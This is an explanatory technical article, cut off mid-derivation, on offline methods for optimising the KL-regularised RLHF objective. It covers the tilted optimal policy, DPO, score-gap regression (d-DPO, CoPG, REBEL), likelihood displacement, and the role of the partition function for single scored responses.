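# Offline methods for optimising the RLHF objective from proxy reward scores

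## What is the RLHF objective, and what does it mean to optimise it offline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning has taught it to imitate good answers to sample prompts. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to how it behaved before RLHF.

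That last stage takes the most compute because, in its classic form, the language model has to keep generating new answers as it trains, and the reward model has to keep scoring them. Offline methods optimise the same objective using only a stored set of answers and their scores. This can work because the objective, once written down exactly, has a known solution.

### Policy, reference policy and reward model

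"Policy" is reinforcement learning's word for a rule of action. Here it means the language model seen as a probability distribution: given a prompt x, it assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed copy of the starting model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

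$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It grows large when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference would almost never produce.

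The reward model has to get from comparisons to numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of winning a comparison to a gap in hidden scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs in which annotators preferred y_w to y_l.

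The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point, and a score of 2 may mean different things on different prompts.

The score is a proxy for human judgement, which is itself noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects agreement rates from three early RLHF projects. Annotators agreed with one another 68% or 72% of the time, and with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds that a finite set of comparisons cannot cover the whole space of prompts and responses, and that a reward model often performs poorly on responses unlike those it was trained on. Training a policy against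 the score tends to move the policy towards such responses, which can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward rises while true quality falls.

### The objective and its exact optimum

The RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

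averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference (some papers write τ or η for it).

Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues show, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, so the penalty does more than compensate for inaccurate scores. It preserves the variety and fluency of the original model. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

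The optimum follows from a few lines of algebra, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in full. Fix a prompt and write the KL term as an expectation, so that the whole objective is an average over the policy's responses:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Divide by −β. Maximising J is now the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the fraction:

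$$-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the denominator, added up over all responses, does not come to 1. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

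Z(x) is the partition function. The distribution π* is the tilted distribution: the reference policy, reweighted towards high scores and normalised. Putting both back into the objective gives an identity that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes the centre of the analysis:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\big[\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, and maximising the reward under a KL penalty is the same problem as matching the policy to π*.

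The identity also covers the realistic case in which no setting of the network's weights reproduces π* exactly. The best available policy is then the one closest to π* in this KL divergence. Researchers call it the *reverse* KL because it averages over the policy's responses rather than the target's. It penalises a policy heavily for putting probability where the target has almost none, and comparatively little for missing part of what the target covers.

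Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the form of the optimum follows from the objective and does not depend on the optimiser. Different training algorithms therefore approximate the same π*.

Computing π* directly is impractical because it requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of just 100 tokens. Estimating Z(x) by sampling is often impractical too. Z(x) equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, but when β is small, that average depends on rare responses with very high scores. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1. Much of the design of offline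 methods concerns how to handle Z(x).

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the equation on which most of those methods rest:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For any policy, the quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is its implicit reward for the response y. At the optimum, the implicit reward equals the actual score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Calculating the implicit reward takes little compute, because a language model can find the probability of a given text in one pass, without generating anything.

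### Four responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the highest-scoring response is also the least likely. At β = 1, each response's weight is its reference probability times exp(score), which gives 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009. The weights add up to Z ≈ 4.70, and dividing each by Z gives the optimum in the third column below.

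| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 0) | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.007 | under 0.0001 |
| B (score 1) | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.041 | under 0.0001 |
| C (score 2) | 0.2 | 0.314 | 0.203 | 0.0001 |
| D (score 3) | 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.749 | 0.9999 |
| Expected reward | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.69 | 3.00 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 2.30 |

At β = 1 the optimum has an objective value of 2.08 − 0.54, or about 1.55, which equals log Z, as the identity requires. The untrained reference scores 1.00. A policy that always answered D would get the full reward of 3, but subtracting its KL penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30 leaves 0.70, which is lower than the untrained reference's score.

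Lowering β weakens the penalty and shifts more probability toward higher-scoring responses. Response D has three quarters of the probability at β = 0.5 and almost all of it at β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. If C had also scored 3, C and D would share the probability in the limit, in the same 2:1 ratio as under the reference.

The implicit rewards of the β = 1 optimum are about −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. These are the original scores, all shifted down by log Z, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

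### Two routes to the optimum

Matrenok and colleagues sort the algorithms into "policy improvement" and "policy fitting", and the distinction is a good guide to what can run offline.

Policy improvement optimises the objective directly. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These steps then repeat with the updated policy.

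Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the classic algorithm for optimising the RLHF objective. In RLHF, it samples responses from a recent copy of the policy and subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. A separate value network predicts the reward, and the difference between the reward and that prediction, called the advantage, determines whether a token's probability goes up or down. PPO also clips the ratio of new to old probability, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 on any one batch. PPO needs a lot of memory because, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out, four large models have to be loaded together: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model.

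Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*'s runs) and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For a group containing A, B, C and D once each, the mean would be 1.5, the standard deviation about 1.12, and the advantages −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

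PPO and GRPO both rely on averages over responses from roughly the current policy, so they can't be expected to give the same result on old data. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Subtracting a baseline from the reward is harmless when the samples come from the current policy, because the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages out to zero. When the samples come from elsewhere, it generally does not, and a poorly chosen baseline biases the update. Reweighting the samples can correct for the mismatch, but the weights can vary wildly.

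Policy fitting starts from the equation that links a response's score to its implicit reward. The optimal policy satisfies this equation for every response, regardless of its source. Each stored response and its score therefore give a condition that the optimal policy must meet, and training can adjust the policy until these conditions hold, without sampling new responses.

Offline fitting does require coverage, meaning that the stored responses have to represent those that a good policy would give. Suppose the dataset in the running example held only A and B. Even with Z known exactly, fitting would set their probabilities at 0.085 and 0.173, but the remaining 0.74 could be split in any proportion between C and D, the two best responses, because the data would contain no information about them. For the full-scale problem, Xiong and colleagues argue informally that convergence to the true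 optimum would take an infinite dataset covering the whole space of prompts and responses. The guarantee also applies only at the exact optimum. Away from it, no theorem links a fall in the loss to a rise in the expected reward, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes of the best-known fitting method.

### What "offline" means

Training is *offline* when the set of responses is fixed and the policy generates nothing while it trains. It is *online* when the current policy keeps generating new responses as it changes. *Iterative* or semi-online training falls between the two, with the policy generating a batch of responses, training on it for a while, and then generating another. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this range using F, the number of times new data arrive over T training steps. F = 1 is offline and F = T is fully on-policy. They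 call anything above F = 1 "online", which is broader than the definition here.

Whether training is *off-policy* depends on which model's distribution the responses follow. Responses generated by the reference policy are on-policy only at the very start of training, when the trained policy and the reference are still identical. They become off-policy after the first update, and increasingly so as training continues. Offline training is therefore almost necessarily off-policy, but training can also be off-policy without being offline, for example if a policy trains on an endless stream of new responses from another model.

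"Online" and "offline" describe the data more than the loss function. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly refreshed data stream is in effect an online one. Conversely, *Humanline* (2025) discusses "offline PPO", which applies PPO's loss to static data.

The theoretical literature also uses "offline" in a quite different sense. Xiong and colleagues call learning offline if it uses no further *human* feedback, so they list PPO with a fixed reward model as an offline method, although it constantly samples from the policy. *RLHF Workflow* uses the same definition. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), online RLHF means that new preference data keep updating both the reward estimate and the policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization*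 (2025) follows the sampling-based usage and counts original RLHF as online.

The clash matters when comparing results, because "online beats offline" may mean that fresh human labels help, or that fresh samples help when an old reward model scores them. Only the human labels add information about what people want. New samples scored by a fixed reward model only show where the proxy reward is high among the policy's current responses, so any benefit from them needs another explanation.

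### How direct preference optimisation removes the partition function

The best-known fitting method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It gets rid of Z by never looking at one response alone. Take two responses to the same prompt, write the equation for the score of each, and subtract:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

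The term β log Z(x) appeared in both equations and has vanished. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only this difference, so the chance that people prefer y_1 to y_2 can be written with the optimal policy and the reference alone. Replace the unknown optimum with the policy under training, π_θ, fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

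This is the reward model's training loss with the implicit reward s_θ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, so in principle the cancellation removes nothing needed to identify that policy.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β × σ(implicit reward of loser − implicit reward of winner). Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. When D is preferred to A and β = 1, the weight starts at 0.5, because both implicit rewards are zero. It falls to 0.047 once the margin between them reaches 3, the true gap in scores. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry, about 95% of them pick D and 5% pick A. The average gradients from these two groups cancel at a margin of 3,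 so training settles at the true gap.

A margin of 3 fixes only the ratio between two probabilities, making D about five times as likely as A. The optimum has this ratio (0.427 against 0.085), but so does a policy that gives them 0.05 and 0.01. Comparisons that link all four responses would determine the whole distribution here, since the probabilities must add up to 1. With a real model, the dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so some of the probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

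DPO usually uses human comparisons, but a proxy reward can supply the comparisons instead. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and made six preference pairs from each set of four. In the running example, this procedure would record that D beat A and that D beat C, but not that the reward gaps were 3 and 1.

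### The forms a score can take

Stored scores can enter training in other ways, which preserve different amounts of the information in them. The *difference* between two scores can be the target. D scores 3 and B scores 1, so the policy trains until its implicit rewards for them differ by 2. A *single value*, such as D's score of 3, can also be a target without a second response, but Z then no longer cancels and the method has to handle it. A score can act as a *weight* on ordinary supervised training, where at β = 1 a copy of D would count exp(3), or about 20, times as much as a copy of A. Two scores can be converted into a *pair probability*, a soft label under which D beats B with probability 0.88 instead of 1. Finally, a *threshold* can reduce each score to a good or bad label. A threshold of 2 labels C and D good and A and B bad, which discards the difference between C and D.

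## How can the difference between two reward scores train a policy?

DPO cancels the partition function by comparing two responses, but it trains only on which of them won. If a reward model has scored both, training can also use the size of the difference, because the partition function cancels in the same way. At the optimum, the gap between the two implicit rewards equals the gap between the two scores, which is 3 for D and A. An ordinary regression can therefore train the policy, with its implicit reward gap as the prediction and the score gap as the target.

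### Regression onto the score gap

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, call their version distilled DPO, or d-DPO. Its loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{d-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-[s_\theta(y_1)-s_\theta(y_2)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the pair D and A contributes 3² = 9 to the loss. The loss on that pair reaches zero when the gap between their implicit rewards is 3.

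If the loss is zero on every possible pair, the policy is optimal. The score minus the implicit reward is then the same number c for every response to the prompt, so π_θ = π_ref × exp((r − c)/β). Probabilities must sum to 1, so c must equal β log Z(x). The regression therefore determines the partition function Z(x) without computing it separately.

The proof by Fisch and colleagues requires the reference policy to give every response nonzero probability and the dataset to cover every pair of responses, which no real dataset comes close to doing. The scores can come from any source, as long as they are finite and fixed. They need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the share of unit tests that a program passes would work as well as a learned reward. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because it scores the stored responses once, before training starts.

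The difference from DPO shows up in the gradient. A step of gradient descent on the squared loss moves the weights along

$$2\beta\,\big(\Delta r-\Delta s_\theta\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

where Δr is the score gap and Δs_θ the implicit gap. For D and A the error term is 3 at the start, 1 once the implicit gap has reached 2, and 0 at the target. If the gap overshoots, the sign flips and the update pulls it back. DPO's push on a single label never reaches zero or changes sign. Mixed labels from many annotators would hold the gap at 3, but a typical dataset has one label per pair, and with a single record that D beat A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap goes to infinity. Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens at every optimum of the DPO loss when the pairs share no responses and the policy is flexible enough. Raising β slows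 the drift without changing where it ends.

### The same update, derived from policy gradients

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, started from the other end, with the question of why online updates fail on old data. A policy gradient raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Including the KL penalty, the reward in question is the regularised reward, R_θ(y) = r(x,y) − s_θ(y). For a pair of stored responses, Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) uses the regularised reward of each one as the baseline for the other:

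$$\big(R_\theta(y_1)-R_\theta(y_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The first bracket equals Δr − Δs_θ, so this is the d-DPO gradient up to a constant factor. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that the CoPG objective is a constant minus a multiple of the squared regression error, so the two methods are the same on pairs.

The policy-gradient derivation shows why the choice of baseline matters, which is hidden in the regression. At the optimum, every response to a given prompt has the same regularised reward, β log Z(x), or about 1.55 in the running example at β = 1. Subtracting the average regularised reward over the stored data therefore leaves zero for every response, regardless of its source. A different baseline, such as the policy's average raw reward, leaves a remainder, which causes the off-policy bias that Richemond and colleagues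 warned of.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three possible responses, whose rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. They trained on 10,000 stored pairs in which the worst response made up 70% of the responses on one side and 90% on the other. CoPG converged to the optimum. A policy gradient without a baseline ended up worse than the untrained policy, and one that used the policy's average reward as its baseline converged to the wrong policy.

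CoPG's guarantee requires the two responses in a pair to come independently from distributions that can produce every response the reference policy can. The two distributions may differ and may be unknown. This is a practical advantage over reweighting old samples, which requires each response's probability under whatever produced it, because human-written text has no such probability.

### REBEL: a new reference every round

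Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same squared loss inside a loop. In round t the reference is the policy from the previous round, π_t, and a step size η takes the place of 1/β:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

One response, y, comes from the current policy, and the other, y′, comes from a base distribution μ, which can be a stored dataset or the current policy. REBEL is therefore iterative by design, although each round is an offline regression. A first round on responses sampled from the starting model is d-DPO with β = 1/η.

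Changing the reference between rounds changes the policy that training aims for. If the first round is solved perfectly, the implicit gap between D and A returns to zero when measured from the new reference, and the second round adds another 3. Two rounds at η = 1 give the original reference reweighted by exp(2r), which is the β = 0.5 optimum of the running example, with three quarters of the probability on D. The number of rounds therefore helps determine how far the policy moves from the original model.

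Gao and colleagues also replace the all-pairs condition with a bound that tolerates error. If each round's regression has an average squared error of at most ε on its own data, then the best policy after T rounds falls short of any comparison policy's expected reward by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

C measures coverage as the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability of a response and the base distribution's. With the original reference as the base, the β = 1 optimum of the running example has C ≈ 4.3, and D is the response with that ratio. If the base never produces D, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Also drawing y from stored data instead of the current policy introduces a second factor of the same kind, which measures how badly those data match the policy as it changes.

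### Several responses and other distances

A prompt often has more than two scored responses. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial model that Cohere trained partly with CoPG, gives the loss for k responses "of arbitrary origin":

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i>j}\big(R_\theta(y_i)-R_\theta(y_j)\big)^2$$

Each response then gets a push proportional to its regularised reward minus the average regularised reward of the other responses. At the start of training on all four responses, D's push is 3 minus the average of 0, 1 and 2, which is +2. C gets +0.67, B −0.67 and A −2. When the responses are sampled from the current policy, this is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simple online policy-gradient method that several labs use instead of PPO.

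*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits these losses and several others into one framework, in which every method minimises a distance between the implicit gap and a target gap. One distance is the squared error. The other is the KL divergence from the target's win probability to the policy's, where the logistic function converts each gap into a win probability.

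| Method | Distance | Responses per prompt | Target for D over A | Target for D over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | squared | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d-DPO, CoPG on pairs | squared | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| RLOO | squared, against the mean of the others | 2 or more, freshly sampled | 3 | 1 |

When the target gap is infinite, the win probability is 1 and the KL distance reduces to the DPO loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as a safer alternative to DPO, sets the same finite target for every winner. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) fits the framework less well because it drops the reference policy and compares average log-probabilities per token, with a fixed margin between winner and loser. Sun and colleagues can reproduce it only by setting the margin to zero and using a "reference" that is not a valid probability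 distribution. PPO falls outside the framework because it assigns credit token by token.

Fisch and colleagues point out that IPO's fixed target can shrink the gap between two responses when more correct comparisons are added. If IPO is trained at β = 1 on D over C, C over B and B over A, each comparison contributes 0.5, so D ends up 1.5 above A. Adding the other three correct comparisons gives every pair a target of 0.5. These targets conflict, and the best compromise puts D only 0.75 above A. Reward score differences add up consistently, so if D scores 3 above A, regression on the differences gives a gap of 3 in both cases.

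The two distances have the same exact optimum when the target is the true score gap, but they weight errors differently during training. For D and A at the start of training, the squared distance gives a push of 3 and the KL distance about 0.45. If the score gap were 10, the pushes would be 10 and 0.5. The widest gaps therefore account for much of the total push in squared regression, and an occasional outlier score from the reward model can dominate a batch. With four responses at once, the KL version compares two softmax distributions, one over the scores and one over the implicit rewards. Its initial pushes are about +0.39 for D, −0.01 for C, −0.16 for B and −0.22 for A, so the second-best response is initially pushed down slightly. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive another loss for explicit scores that has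 DPO as its special case for pairs.

### Why both probabilities can fall

All these losses depend on the policy only through gaps between implicit rewards, so when the data contain only D and A, a policy that gives D a probability of 0.05 and A a probability of 0.01 minimises them. The loss has dropped from 9 to zero, but the best response is half as likely as before, and B and C, which are not in the data, hold 94% of the probability.

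The average score still rises in this example because A was the worst response. Training only on C and D, the two best responses, can lower it. Their target gap is 1, and a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0136 fits that gap perfectly. If B stays at 0.3 and A gets the remaining probability, the expected reward falls from 1.00 to 0.36.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls as the loss falls. Its analysis covers any convex loss on the difference between two log-probabilities, including DPO, IPO and REBEL, so switching from labels to scores does not remove the problem. The paper calls displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

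They found both even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". With "Sure" preferred to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

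The explanation that Razin and colleagues offer is similarity. A network represents text as vectors, and two responses with similar vectors share most of the weights that determine their probabilities. Pushing the loser down drags the winner along. What the update does reinforce is the *difference* between the two vectors. For a pair such as "Sure" and "Yes", subtraction removes most of the shared meaning, and the direction left over may favour an unrelated or even opposite word. To find the risky pairs in a dataset, they add up the network's internal vectors over each response and compute

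$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\|h^+\|^2$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums for the preferred and dispreferred response. A higher score means a more similar pair. Fisch and colleagues reach a compatible result for a toy model that ignores word order: DPO moves probability towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers another explanation. It shows that a DPO step raises a response's likelihood when its true win probability exceeds the one the model currently implies, and lowers it otherwise. A good response can therefore lose probability because the model's implied win probability for it is already too high. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reviews a further explanation, the "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland described, in which the push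 against rejected responses dominates the gradient and the freed probability goes to whichever token was already most likely.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both the winner and the loser fall on test data too, so memorising the training pairs cannot be the whole explanation. In a vision-language model trained with DPO, *ACPO* (2026) found that the winner's implicit reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the loser's fell to −25. This case is mild, because a positive implicit reward means the winner is still more likely than under the reference. The harm should be greatest where few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to earlier reports that DPO tends to damage performance in mathematics and reasoning.

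### Ways to hold the winner up

A finite target removes one cause, which is that DPO keeps pushing the loser's probability towards zero without end. Fisch and colleagues show that under d-DPO the loser's probability has a definite best value *for any given probability of the winner*. The winner's probability remains free, though, so the examples with D above apply fully to d-DPO.

The common remedy is to add a supervised term that directly rewards the winner's log-probability. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one such method, Reasoning Preference Optimization (RPO), which is different from Sun and colleagues' framework of the same abbreviation. In the experiments of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the extra term worked as intended, keeping the winner's implicit reward within about 0.07 of zero while the loser's fell to −14.2.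 But the term also pulls the policy towards imitating stored winners regardless of their scores, which moves the solution away from the tilted distribution.

It is less clear whether the supervised term improves the final model. Razin and colleagues prevented the loss of refusals more effectively by filtering out the most similar pairs than by adding a supervised term. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested DPO with the supervised term and Cal-DPO, which anchors the implicit rewards to fixed values. Both scored about half as much as plain DPO on the two measures reported (4.25 and 4.56 against 9.37 on one of them). The paper promotes a rival method, but its results do show that keeping the winner's likelihood up doesn't guarantee a better model.

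Two newer approaches change the loss itself. ACPO's loss acts mostly on the loser. In the ACPO paper's own runs, the winner's implicit reward stayed near +10, and the margin was slightly wider than DPO's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. The resulting method, SquaredPO, reduced the fall in winners' probabilities on two datasets but did not eliminate it. SquaredPO also no longer optimises the RLHF objective as defined here, because changing the penalty changes the optimum.

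More coverage addresses the cause of the problem, because if the data link all four responses, no probability can shift to unscored ones. REBEL's new samples help in a similar way, since a response that gains probability by accident in one round is likely to be sampled and scored in the next.

### Do score gaps beat plain preferences?

The early evidence mostly favoured scores. Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using the reward model both to score the stored summaries and to pick the winner of each pair for DPO and IPO. With β tuned separately for each method, CoPG reached the highest reward, followed by IPO and then DPO. In theory, DPO would have found the same optimum as CoPG here if it had been given many independent rankings of each pair, but it was given only one. The comparison reports reward but not KL divergence, so it does not establish which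 method did best on the full objective.

Gao and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept the best and worst by reward score, and trained one model with DPO and another with a single round of REBEL on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, and DPO won 44.9%. Most of REBEL's advantage was limited to this metric, since it scored 41.8% to DPO's 41.6% without the correction, and 8.13 to 8.11 on MT-Bench, another chat test. The gap was wider in their online summarisation runs, where an iterative DPO differed from REBEL only in using win labels instead of score gaps. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for iterative DPO, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

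Scores helped most clearly when the preference data were skewed. Fisch and colleagues built summarisation datasets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each. When the longer summary won at most half the time, d-DPO beat both DPO and IPO, and a pessimistic version that hedges across several reward models generally did better still. On ordinary helpfulness data, d-DPO had no advantage over DPO, and each won 48.2% of the time in a direct comparison.

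Later work has made squared regression seem a less obvious choice. Matrenok and colleagues tried to beat REBEL with a method that needs only one response. Sun and colleagues found that offline squared regression did worse than DPO, while the KL distance did about as well as DPO. The squared and KL runs used the same scores, so the likelier weakness is the squared distance, which weights wide gaps heavily.

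## How can a single scored response train a policy?

Regression on score gaps needs two scored responses to the same prompt, but much feedback doesn't come in pairs. When someone clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, the log records one prompt, one response and one rating. Richemond and colleagues argue that such records are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons by paid raters. They add that comparisons get harder to collect as models improve, because raters must choose between two strong responses.

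Matrenok and colleagues point out that pairs can also give a poor signal when both responses are better than what the model usually produces. In the running example, the optimal policy at β = 1 raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.314 and that of D from 0.1 to 0.427. But regression on the pair C and D starts by lowering the probability of C, because it uses only the difference between the two responses. Separate targets would raise both probabilities and leave less room for probability to shift to responses outside the data.

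### Why the partition function comes back

At the optimum, a response's implicit reward equals its score minus β log Z(x). This constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but training on D alone requires it. At β = 1, the correct target for D's implicit reward is 3 − 1.55 = 1.45. Using the raw score of 3 as the target would give D a probability of 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.0, which is impossible. Subtracting the constant also removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to every score adds 5 to β log Z(x), so the targets stay the same.

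The obvious remedy is to estimate Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, by sampling. Only the scores enter that average, which lets Matrenok and colleagues work out how noisy the estimate is. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an estimate from n samples has a standard deviation of about

$$\mathrm{std}\big(\beta\log\hat Z(x)\big)\approx\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

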